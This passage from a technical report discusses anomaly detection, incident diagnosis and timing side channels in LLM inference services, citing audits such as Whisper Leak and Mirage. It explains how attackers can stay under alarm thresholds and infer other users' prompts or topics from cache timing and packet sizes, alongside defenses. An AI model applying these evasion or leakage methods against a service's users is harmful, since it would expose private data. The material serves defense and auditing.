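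*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when intrusions on a computer network are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. In its example, a network produces a million log entries a day, and two intrusions affect ten entries each. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector never missed an intrusion. The paper also cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

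Base rates also affect how to interpret published test results. Du and colleagues, who tested detection by injecting faults, report an F1 score of 0.98 for distinguishing anomalies from workload changes. If half the windows in such a test contained a fault, and precision and recall were both 98%, the false-alarm rate would be 2%. At that rate, the detector would produce about 8,640 false alarms a month on the 50 endpoints.

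### Waiting for more evidence

Requiring several abnormal windows in a row can remove many false alarms. The table shows the number of false incidents in 30 days on the 50 endpoints, where an incident is one unbroken run of alarms. In the last column, each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next window.

| Windows required in a row | False incidents, independent windows | False incidents, correlated windows |
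|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 216 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 54 |

With independent windows, a rule that requires three flagged windows in a row would give one false incident in almost 200 years. It would still catch the hour-long attack more than 99% of the time, but detection would take at least 15 minutes, so the rule would miss any shorter attack. With correlated windows, the operator would have 54 false incidents for one real attack, so fewer than 2% of incidents would be real.

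Combining different signals has a similar weakness, because a busy period tends to raise both TPOT and queue length. If each had a 0.1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, both would give a false alarm in the same window only about 0.4 times a month. If each also detected 90% of attacks, about 96% of joint alarms would be real. But if 30% of the false TPOT alarms came with a false queue alarm, there would be about 130 joint false alarms a month, and only 7% of all joint alarms would be real.

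The most useful second signal is one whose errors have different causes from the first's, such as an account's spending compared with its own history. But a rule that requires two signals can miss attacks that affect only one. The Engorgio attack described earlier raised TPOT by 39% without lengthening average TTFT, so a rule that required both to rise would have missed it.

It also helps to reduce the work that false alarms cause. The LatencyPrism monitor normally collects a few measurements and adds less than 0.5% to the processor's work. An alarm can automatically start detailed tracing, which adds about 7% but records what the software and hardware were doing. Automatic tracing can also catch brief faults that would end before a person could investigate. Four hundred short traces a month are a manageable load, and an engineer needs to review only the cases that still look suspicious afterward.

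### Matching the measurements to a cause

Most serious incidents have ordinary causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents on an LLM service at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Another 20% came from infrastructure problems such as faulty machines, 16% from model configuration and 4% from operations. Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents, and in 48% the engineers only watched the service.

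None of the four categories is for attacks, so these figures do not show how common attacks are. In one of the study's cases, bursts of traffic and requests with unusually high sampling settings overwhelmed some vision and reasoning models. The engineers set limits on those settings and on individual clients. The same measurements and response would fit a deliberate attack with compute-heavy requests.

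The table shows what each common cause should do to a busy service with a fixed number of machines and continuous batching.

| Cause | TTFT | TPOT | Requests completed per second | Tokens per request | Queue | Spread across customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular surge | Rises | Rises somewhat | Rises to the maximum | Usual | Grows | Many customers send more |
| Flood | Rises | Rises somewhat | Rises to the maximum | Usual | Grows | Often a few accounts send far more |
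| Expensive requests | Little change at first | Rises | Falls | Rise | Short at first | Often a few accounts send costly requests |
| Full memory | Rises sharply | Rises, with pauses | Falls | Usual or high | Grows | Everyone on the machine is slower |
| Lost prefix cache | Rises, most for long prompts | Rises slightly | Falls | Usual | May grow | Customers who reuse prompts are slower |
| Cold start | High for a few minutes | May be high for a few minutes | Low at first | Usual | Briefly longer | Everyone sent to the new copy is slower |
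| Hardware fault | Usually rises | Usually rises | Falls | Usual | May grow | Everyone on one machine is slower |
| Software release | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | May change | Longer or shorter | Everyone on the new version is affected |
| Substituted model | Usually falls | Usually falls | May rise | May change | Usually shorter | Everyone sent to the substitute is affected |

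Several causes can occur together. For example, memory often fills up because of a surge or an attack, so an operator who finds a full KV cache still has to identify which requests filled it.

The rows for a popular surge and a flood differ mainly in the last column, because the extra load is the same whether a news story about the product or an attacker causes it.

The most useful extra measurement is how many requests each account sends compared with its past. If 5,000 accounts send slightly more than usual, a surge is likely. If 20 accounts send nearly all the extra requests, the cause could be a flood or a large customer's legitimate batch job.

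A careful attacker may spread the flood over many new accounts, so account age is also worth checking. Suppose surges are 20 times as common as floods, and most of the extra traffic comes from accounts less than a day old in 90% of floods but only 2% of surges. With these invented figures, seeing such traffic multiplies the odds of a flood rather than a surge by 45, from 20 to 1 against to 2.25 to 1 in favor, a probability of 69%. That may justify a temporary limit on new accounts, but probably not a permanent ban, since a popular product also attracts real new customers.

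**Lost prefix cache or hardware fault.** If TTFT doubles while TPOT, the request rate and the token counts hardly change, the engine may have stopped reusing stored prompts. At the speeds given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, a 5,000-token prompt takes about 47 milliseconds to read with 60% of it cached, and about 97 milliseconds with only 10% cached.

An overheating GPU that lowers its clock speed could have much the same effect, because a lower clock speed slows prefill but may barely affect decode. The number of cached tokens per request distinguishes the two causes, since it falls from 3,000 to 500 if the cache is the problem and stays at 3,000 if the GPU is.

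Comparing machines can confirm a hardware fault. *Kunlun Anomaly Troubleshooter* (2025) compares parallel workers with one another and each worker with its own repeated pattern. If one GPU slows down while others with the same software and similar requests do not, the cause is probably local to that machine.

A lost cache can have an innocent or a hostile cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made to the company's coding tool on March 26, 2026. The change was meant to remove old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug removed it again on every later turn, so those requests kept missing the cache. Anthropic believes this also explains why some customers reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. An operator could identify this kind of fault by grouping cache misses by software version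 and session history.

### Which logs to combine

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect attacks as part of normal operation and keep the records needed to investigate them. They list useful logs for 14 kinds of threat. For denial of service, they recommend combining records from several parts of the system:

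- errors at the gateway, especially codes 429 (too many requests) and 503 (service unavailable)
- the size of each prompt, and the time and cost of splitting it into tokens
- cache hit rates and the number of nearly identical prompts
- the cost of serving each user compared with a baseline and with the tasks completed
- for AI agents, the number of steps and tool calls that each request causes, and the length of the tool queue.

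Gateway error logs show when the service began to reject requests, and prompt-size logs show whether the requests changed. If serving one user takes more compute than before but that user completes no more tasks, the extra work may be deliberate waste.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cache hit rate that falls from 40% to 2% while many prompts are at least 99% similar to one another. This could mean that an attacker is adding random text to the same request to avoid the cache. However, random text at the end of a prompt defeats a cache that stores complete requests, but not a prefix cache.

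To combine the logs, the operator needs to record the time, request ID, account, machine, and model and software version in each one. It makes sense to start with the release log, because checking whether anything changed just before the alarm takes seconds. Comparing machines then shows whether the problem is local. If all machines are affected and no release explains it, the operator can look at which accounts changed their behavior.

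To detect changes to a deployed model, the same paper recommends logging every change to the store of approved models, verifying digital signatures, and comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights with a trusted value before loading them. It also recommends watching for programs that try to attach to the model's memory and for changes to settings such as the path to the model file. An operator can check for the "substituted model" row far more reliably with a hash than with timing, provided the attacker hasn't also compromised the software that checks the hash. An outside customer can't inspect these records.

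Zhang and colleagues propose these checks in a position paper and do not test them. Each new check also adds false alarms. An operator who monitored 20 signals on each of the 50 endpoints, checking every five minutes with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per signal, would get 8,640 false alarms in 30 days. Most of the extra logs are therefore more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising one.

### Faults that spoil answers without slowing them

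Some faults make a model's answers worse but may leave its timing unchanged. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. The bugs are a useful test of the method because none was an attack, and users noticed worse answers before Anthropic found the cause.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because later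 messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server.

The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an answer in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third involved a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and settings.

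The postmortem doesn't report response times, so we can only infer whether timing would have revealed the bugs. Choosing the wrong token takes about as long as choosing the right one, so the second and third bugs probably had little effect on TPOT, though they might have changed the length of some answers. Anthropic later replaced the fast method with an exact one and accepted a minor loss of efficiency, so a timing alarm might have been more likely to go off after the repair than during the fault.

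The routing bug was more likely to affect timing because it sent requests to differently configured servers. If those servers had been twice as slow, sending them 0.8% of requests would have raised average TPOT from 35 milliseconds to 35.3, too small a change for either rule in the earlier example to detect quickly. When the share reached 16%, more than three weeks after the bug appeared, average TPOT would have reached 40.6 milliseconds, and CUSUM would have raised an alarm within about 15 minutes on average.

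Joining the logs would have helped more than timing alone. A routing log with each request's prompt length and server type could have shown that short prompts were going to the wrong servers, even if they ran at normal speed. Anthropic also writes that negative reports rose sharply on August 29 but that its staff did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change. A shared timeline of complaints and configuration changes would have shown the two together.

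To detect this kind of fault, an operator has to test the answers as well as their timing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. An operator can test both answers and timing with a single probe request by asking a question with a known answer and recording the response and its latency.

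Faster answers can also accompany lower quality. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. It reversed the change about a month later after users complained about quality. In April, it told the models to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and withdrew the instruction after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Both changes would tend to shorten total response times. A customer who saw only the faster answers could suspect a substituted model, while an alarm set only for slowdowns would not have gone off.

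### Attackers who stay within the limits

An attacker who knows or guesses the alarm rules can keep every measurement below its limit. In the CUSUM example, an attack that raises TPOT by only half a millisecond takes about 12 hours on average to trigger an alarm. The attacker can stop after an hour, let the sum fall back toward zero and start again. Such an attack barely slows responses, but it can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

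An attacker can also stay within the limit on each account by using many accounts, as in the Chatter Attack tests. To catch people who send many queries to extract a model's training data, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that repeatedly come close to their quota without exceeding it. This could also reveal a slow overload attack. The number of times an account comes close to its quota needs its own baseline, because legitimate software often slows itself down to stay just within a quota.

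The operator can also combine several small deviations. Suppose TPOT, queue length, tokens per request and cost are each 2 standard deviations above normal. None reaches a limit of 3, but if the four signals are independent, the combined score is:

(2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / √4 = 4

Independent signals would rarely reach this score by chance. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the denominator becomes √10 and the score falls to about 2.5, below the limit again. The operator therefore has to measure how strongly the signals are normally correlated. An attacker can also weaken the attack until the combined score looks normal, although this reduces the damage too.

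Alternatively, the attacker can trigger harmless alarms until the staff stop responding. Axelsson notes that security experts recognized this weakness in ordinary burglar alarms long ago. Automatic limits are less vulnerable because they don't depend on anyone's attention. For example, all new accounts could share one pool of tokens, so opening more accounts would give an attacker no extra capacity. But honest new customers would have to share that pool with the attacker.

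## What response times reveal to outsiders

Response times can also be a side channel that reveals private information about a service's users. An LLM service can leak information this way because its speed depends on what users write, what the model answers and what the cache contains. An image classifier leaks little because it takes the same time to process a holiday photo as a medical scan.

Two kinds of outsider can exploit response times. Another customer of the service can send requests and time the answers. They can't see other users' traffic, but they can learn about it when one user's prompt makes another user's request faster. An eavesdropper only records the encrypted packets that pass between a user and the service. The customer mainly measures time to first token (TTFT), while the eavesdropper measures the size and timing of packets, so a defense against one often does nothing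 against the other.

### What a shared cache reveals

If all customers share one prefix cache, one customer can learn about another's prompts from response times. At the speeds given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, an idle server reads a new 5,000-token prompt in about 107 milliseconds. If 95% of the prompt is already in the cache, the server takes about 12 milliseconds. A customer who gets the faster time for a prompt they have never sent can conclude that somebody else recently sent one with the same beginning.

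A cache hit is harmless if the prompt begins with a common phrase. But if the prompt begins with the text of a confidential contract, a hit shows that someone else has the document and is asking a model about it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent, and then prompts that shared the first 95% of those letters. They compared the time to first token (TTFT) of the later prompts with that of entirely new ones, using 250 measurements of each kind and a very strict threshold for statistical significance.

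The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model shared the cache only within a customer's own organization, as OpenAI documented. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their results, so these counts describe autumn 2024 rather than the present.

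A single fast response was nearly always a cache hit, but many slower ones could have been either hits or misses. Timing was also a weaker signal for prompts shorter than about 1,000 tokens. At DeepSeek, which reported the number of cached tokens in its responses, hits and misses took about the same time, so a service can have a cache even if its response times show no difference.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without looking at later ones, which OpenAI had not published. A cache hit showed this because prefix caching is possible only with that design. One customer can discover this alone, so giving each customer a separate cache doesn't prevent it.

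### From detecting a prompt to reconstructing it

Confirming a guess is much easier than reconstructing an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extend a partial guess one token at a time and failed. One extra cached token saves only about 0.02 milliseconds in the example above, far less than the normal variation in network delay. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the service caches the attacker's own guess and the next attempt may hit that cached guess instead.

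Using response times to recover another user's prompt should be easier if the attacker already knows most of it and only has to fill in a name or another short detail. Yan and Zhang (2026) tested such a case on their own server in *Mirage*. The attacker had to identify the name and medical condition in another user's prompt from 500 options for each. Without a defense, the attack found both in 59.4% of cases with a 14-billion-parameter model and 34.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. It never succeeded with a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

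These conditions favored the attacker. The server handled one request at a time, which kept noise low, and the attacker knew the possible answers. But a clinic that uses the same form for every patient would give an attacker much of that knowledge.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often real prompts contain such details. The researchers' software found personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts in three chat collections, and in 76% of those in a collection for training models to follow instructions. These figures probably overstate the number of secrets, because one of the paper's examples of personal information is an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. The researchers also hid the sensitive details and asked a small language model to fill them in. It recovered them in 23% to 53% of cases, depending on the collection, without using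 timing. An attacker can use such a model to narrow down the guesses and then use timing to check them.

### Gateways that merge their customers

A provider can prevent most of this by giving each customer a separate cache, but a gateway can undo the separation. OpenRouter, a popular gateway, normally forwards all its users' requests under its own account, so the provider treats them as a single customer.

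In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested the effect with three providers in November and December 2025. When two accounts contacted a provider directly, neither could detect the other's prompts. The table shows what happened when two users sent requests to the same provider through OpenRouter.

| Provider | Evidence from timing | Cached tokens reported in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Clear: 386 ms for hits, 428 ms for misses | Not reported |
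| Groq | Not significant | Showed hits throughout |
| OpenAI | Not significant | Showed hits in 4.8% of requests |

Timing alone would have revealed the shared cache at only one of the three providers. At the other two, responses included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so an attacker would not have needed to measure response times. Timing could even have misled an attacker, because in direct tests of Groq with a single account, average TTFT was 0.77 seconds for prompts meant to hit the cache and 0.46 seconds for new ones. The price of a request can also reveal a hit, because OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens on its recent models.

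The caches became separate again when OpenRouter's users supplied their own provider keys. Fahey used random text and did not try to recover anyone's real prompt. OpenRouter acknowledged his report, but the paper doesn't describe a fix.

### What makes the signal stronger

Pennas and colleagues measured how the response-time gap between cache hits and misses changes under controlled conditions. A larger model widens the gap because each uncached token takes more work to process, and a longer shared prefix widens it because a miss leaves more tokens to process. A faster GPU or heavy traffic narrows it.

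With a model of half a billion parameters, the gap between hits and misses was negligible. With models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, it became noticeable once the shared text reached a certain length, which was shortest for the largest models. At high request rates, hits and misses became almost impossible to distinguish with any of the models, because the waiting time was much longer than the time a hit saved.

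Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the gap and model size when they tested one commercial service. The two results may be compatible, because a provider is likely to run a large model on more or faster GPUs, which would shorten the time for a miss, whereas Pennas and colleagues ran most of their models on the same type of GPU. An operator therefore has to measure the gap on the real service rather than estimate it from model size.

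### Whether a busy server protects its users

The effect of heavy traffic suggests that the queue on a popular service hides its users' secrets. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary websites. The attack tries to infer from response times whether a visitor is logged in to another site, since a server often takes longer to build a private profile page than an error page.

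They model the server as dividing its capacity equally among all current requests. On average, this gives:

response time = time needed on an idle server / (1 − utilization)

If a server takes 100 milliseconds to produce an error page and 120 to produce a profile page, the average response times are 200 and 240 milliseconds at 50% utilization, and 500 and 600 at 80%. The average gap grows with the load, but the random variation grows even more, so an attacker needs more measurements to tell the pages apart. In a test with WordPress, the two kinds of page became easier to distinguish at 40% utilization when the number of measurements rose from 16 to 100. At 70% utilization, their response times still overlapped heavily after 100 measurements.

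The attacker estimates the current load from their own requests and accounts for it when interpreting the victim's requests. The researchers made 208 attempts on 13 popular websites, using only their own accounts and at most 20 timed requests per attempt.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model of the queue | 132 | 32 | 44 |
| Their earlier model | 113 | 36 | 59 |
| BakingTimer, which doesn't model the queue | 95 | 10 | 103 |

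The new method was correct in 63% of all attempts, compared with 46% for BakingTimer. It was also wrong three times as often. It gives an answer only when it estimates at least a 90% chance of being right, but its answers were right 80% of the time. In the 59 cases where it gave an answer and BakingTimer did not, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Modeling the load therefore recovers some information from noisy measurements, but far from all of it.

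Bozzolan and colleagues write that their method doesn't directly apply to attacks on caches. Timing noise probably protects a prefix cache better than it protects a login page, because an attacker can request the same page 20 times but can test a guess about a cached prompt only once or twice before the guess itself enters the cache.

An attacker needs more measurements when response times vary more. Suppose a cache hit saves 95 milliseconds. By the formula from the section on altered models, telling hits from misses reliably takes about 20 measurements of each if response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and about 180 of each if the standard deviation is 300 milliseconds.

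Even so, an operator shouldn't rely on the queue for privacy. Traffic on many services drops in the early morning, so an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. Buying more GPUs to shorten the queue would also make the remaining differences in response time easier to measure.

### How the rhythm of an answer reveals its content

An eavesdropper can learn about a conversation from response times even if every customer has a separate cache. One reason is speculative decoding, which uses a small model to guess upcoming text. The service produces predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, faster than text the small model often gets wrong.

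*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) was the first paper to exploit differences in response time between easy and hard requests. It compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A preview from January 2024 was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the version released that April was twice as fast on the easy ones.

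On the ChatGPT website, a classifier that used the timing and size of packets distinguished medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time. It also identified a story's language from ten possibilities nearly half the time. Under much stronger assumptions, an attacker who could make a victim's software send the same private text repeatedly recovered phone numbers from open-source systems.

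When the researchers first tried the attack on Claude 3 Opus, they could tell two known prompts apart only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which obscured the time between tokens. But the size of each packet revealed how many tokens it held, and once the researchers used this to correct the timings, they could tell the prompts apart every time.

A timing signature goes out of date like any other baseline. The attack on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but speculative decoding remains in use, and *Speedbumps* (2026) cites this leak as one of the technique's security risks.

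### Recognizing a topic in encrypted traffic

*Whisper Leak* tested a broader attack on 28 commercial models. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each version up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to recognize the topic.

Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing on this data. In the paper's detailed results, the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the models and above 97% for 17, although the paper's text says that 17 exceeded 98%.

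Packet sizes accounted for most of the leak. With timing alone, each model's best score was between 58% and 85%. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing gave only 64%. Timing was more useful when the service sent many tokens together. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing scored 83% and sizes 79%.

The paper also estimates how well the attack would work if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, it projects that a classifier could find between 5% and 20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision, meaning it would flag no unrelated ones.

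This projection depends on very few errors. For four of the 17 models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% if the classifier has to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of those collected, would produce that drop. Even if a test of this size produced no false alarms, the result would be consistent with a true rate of about 13 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers advise a conservative interpretation. The attack clearly reveals information about the topic, but it is less certain that a government could use it to pick out a few people from a large population without accusing many others.

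### Which part of the system leaks

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, from September 2026, compares several kinds of leak under the same conditions. The researchers ran ten open models on their own server and sent each model the same 60 prompts 100 times, which gave 60,000 recordings. The prompts covered six categories, including summaries, code and mathematics.

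A classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the category of an unfamiliar prompt from the response traffic 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and most often confused code with mathematics. (The abstract gives higher figures, 97.7% and 76.7%.)

The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic between the agents and their model about 86% of the time. When given the traffic of only one agent, it was right 67% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organized.

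The benchmark could not separate the model's own speed from the effects of servers and packets. Some of its results suggest that the way the server packs text into packets matters a lot for identifying the model. Features of packet bursts identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for features of packet timing, and removing the timing features didn't lower overall accuracy. Two models with the same architecture were also easy to tell apart, probably because they produced different answers.

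Knowing which part of the system causes the leak would help defenders. If most of the leak comes from packing, a provider could reduce it by changing how the server formats its responses, without changing the model. The benchmark can't identify the cause in commercial services, because all ten models ran behind the same server software and none of the traffic came from a commercial provider.

### Protecting customers from one another

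Giving each customer a separate cache is the simplest defense against attacks by other customers. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches cut the success rate of three published attacks to 1% or less. But median TTFT rose by 44–46% with the 14-billion-parameter model, because the server had to process the same text again for each customer.

The size of that drawback depends on how often different customers send the same text. Yan and Zhang simulated 500 users who all drew prompts from a public collection. Pennas and colleagues cite research that found reuse of up to 30% across users in some datasets, but Nixon and colleagues remark in the paper on their year-long trace that reuse across users is rare.

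In the 5,000-token example, a cache hit saves 95 milliseconds. If 30% of requests benefited from another customer's prompt, giving each customer a separate cache would add an average of about 29 milliseconds to TTFT. If only 2% did, it would add about 2 milliseconds, which most operators could accept. A company's own users can still share a cache, so the company keeps the time savings on the standing instructions it gives its chatbot.

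CacheSolidarity, Pennas and colleagues' system, keeps one shared cache but checks for text that several users reuse in a suspicious way. It stops further sharing of that text only when response times for cache hits and misses differ enough to tell them apart. Compared with separate caches, it increased reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%.

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, also keeps a shared cache, but it hides the hits. It counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive beginning. The first is free. If a second follows soon afterward, Mirage delays the response until it looks like a cache miss:

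added delay = max(0, target TTFT − actual TTFT)

The target, adjusted for prompt length, is slower than about 97% of recent misses. Mirage delays every later token by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change. The delay doesn't affect the GPU, because the gateway holds back only the finished text.

With Mirage, the three attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases. Median time to first token for public prompts rose by at most 1.5%. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model, a first request about a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, and the same request during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

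A small leak remained. Yan and Zhang trained classifiers to distinguish delayed hits from real misses and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only time to first token (TTFT) scored 0.53, and they calculate that an attacker would then need at least 17 requests to learn one bit of information. With the full timing of an answer from the largest model, the score rose to 0.63 and the calculated number of requests fell to about four.

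Mirage also keeps a separate count for each verified customer, so an attacker with 100 verified accounts could apparently make 100 guesses before any delay began. The delay is useless if the response still reports how many tokens came from the cache.

### Hiding the packets

*Whisper Leak* tested three defenses against eavesdroppers. One of them, padding, adds text of random length to each message, which makes packet sizes less informative. It lowered the attack's score on one version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted padding after the researchers contacted them. The researchers consider the remaining risk too small to matter in practice with current methods, although better classifiers could change that.

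Sending several tokens together hides their individual sizes and the time between them. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but the attack's score against GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%. Carlini and Nasr's experience with Claude suggests that a provider should also pad every group to the same size.

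Sending tokens in groups makes the text appear less smoothly. At the 34.78 milliseconds per token used earlier, a group of five arrives every 174 milliseconds, and the first word appears 139 milliseconds later than it would without grouping.

Dummy packets contain no text and exist only to confuse an observer. They lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3% without delaying the answer, but the service sent two to three times as much data.

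Random delay is a poor defense because an attacker who can repeat the test can average it out. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 400 milliseconds to every response to hide the 95-millisecond saving from a cache hit. Users wait 200 milliseconds longer on average, but the attacker needs only about 27 measurements each of hits and misses to detect the saving. Delaying only the hits, by 95 milliseconds each, would hide the average difference while adding less delay.

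The strongest protection is to send packets of equal size at a fixed rate, so the traffic looks the same whatever the model writes. This uses much more data, and the rate has to be slow enough for the model's slowest passages. Outsiders can still see the answer's total length unless the service pads that too.

### When privacy makes audits harder

Some of these defenses remove measurements that customers need. A customer who suspects that the operator has swapped the model may look for a change in TPOT, as described earlier. If the service releases tokens at a fixed rate, TPOT stays the same whatever model produces them. The customer can't tell whether the operator is delaying tokens for privacy or to disguise a cheaper model.

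The defenses differ a lot in this respect. In the table, the scores are the ones from *Whisper Leak* for its GPT-4o mini tests.

| Defense | Observer it stops | Protection | Cost | What the customer can still measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Other customers | Attacks succeed 0–1% of the time | Low if customers rarely send the same text | Everything |
| Mirage | Other customers | Attacks succeed at most 0.4% of the time | Slower responses during suspected attacks | Everything, except TTFT during a suspected attack |
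| Random padding | Eavesdroppers | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | More data | Everything |
| Groups of five tokens | Eavesdroppers | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts | Average TPOT but not single gaps |
| Dummy packets | Eavesdroppers | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the data | Everything |
| Random delay | Both, but weakly | Repeated measurements remove it | Slower responses for everyone | Averages, with more measurements |
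| Equal packets at a fixed rate | Eavesdroppers | Strong | Much more data and delay | Little besides total time |

Padding and dummy packets don't interfere with audits because the customer's software can decrypt the traffic. It can discard the dummy packets and time the real ones, while an eavesdropper can't tell them apart. Separate caches make audits easier because other customers' prompts no longer affect the customer's time to first token (TTFT).

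Mirage could confuse some audits. A customer who checks a model by asking many different questions after the same long introduction behaves much like an attacker. If the operator has classified that introduction as sensitive, Mirage would start to delay the responses, and the customer might report a slowdown even though the GPU had not slowed down. Mirage doesn't count an exact repeat of a request as a new guess, so a simple probe that resends the same request would not trigger the delay.

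The operator loses no timing information in any of these cases, as long as the monitoring software records each token when the engine produces it, not when the gateway sends it. Mirage also needs these internal measurements to calculate its delays. An operator who measures only at the gateway would count the added delay as part of TTFT and could mistake the defense for an attack.

The operator could share these internal timings with customers inside the encrypted response. More than half of the services that Gu and colleagues tested already returned some server timing, often in undocumented fields. With a shared cache, however, such a field gives an attacker a cleaner signal than the response times they can measure themselves. At Replicate, one of the audited providers, the field separated cache hits from misses almost perfectly. These fields are also weak evidence for an audit, because a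 dishonest operator can write any number into them.

### Who should see which timings

Different people need different amounts of detail. The table shows one reasonable arrangement.

| Who | Which timings | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's monitoring software | Queue, prefill and every token, before any added delay | Milliseconds |
| Operator's staff | Percentiles by request type and machine, with single requests only during an investigation | Minutes |
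| Customer | TTFT, average TPOT and total time of their own requests | Milliseconds with separate caches, coarser with a shared one |
| Independent auditor | Internal timings of the auditor's own test requests | Milliseconds |
| Everyone else | Percentiles for the whole service | Hours or days |

Customers get the average time per output token (TPOT) for each answer instead of every gap between tokens, because the individual gaps would also let them estimate how full the server's memory is. That estimate helps an attacker who wants to overload the server. Customers can still estimate memory use from the average, but less precisely.

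An operator that keeps a shared cache could hold each first token until the next multiple of 250 milliseconds after the request arrives. On an idle server, the 12-millisecond hit and the 107-millisecond miss from the earlier example would then both appear after 250 milliseconds. The customer could still detect a large change in the model's speed. For example, if TPOT fell from 35 milliseconds to 20, a 300-token answer would take about 6 seconds instead of 10.6.

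This coarser timing wouldn't protect very long prompts. A 50,000-token prompt takes about a second to read at the same speeds, and a cache hit on 95% of it would save nearly all of that time, which is several quarter-second intervals. Long prompts are also the most likely to contain a whole confidential document, so an operator should at least keep those in separate caches.

An independent auditor needs more detail than a customer, but only about the requests it sent. Those requests should look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest operator could send them to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. The auditor can ask the operator for the internal timings afterward and compare them with times measured from outside. An internal time longer than the measured response time would be impossible. If the internal time is shorter, the difference could come from the network, a delay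 added for privacy, or a false record, so the auditor should also test the model's answers.

If an eavesdropper can infer a topic from the size and timing of packets, an employee or a thief could probably do the same from a log of every token's length and timing, even after the operator has deleted the text. The operator should therefore treat detailed timing logs as user data, restrict access to them, and delete them once they are no longer needed. The baseline needs only the percentiles and histograms for each kind of request, which reveal far less about any one person.
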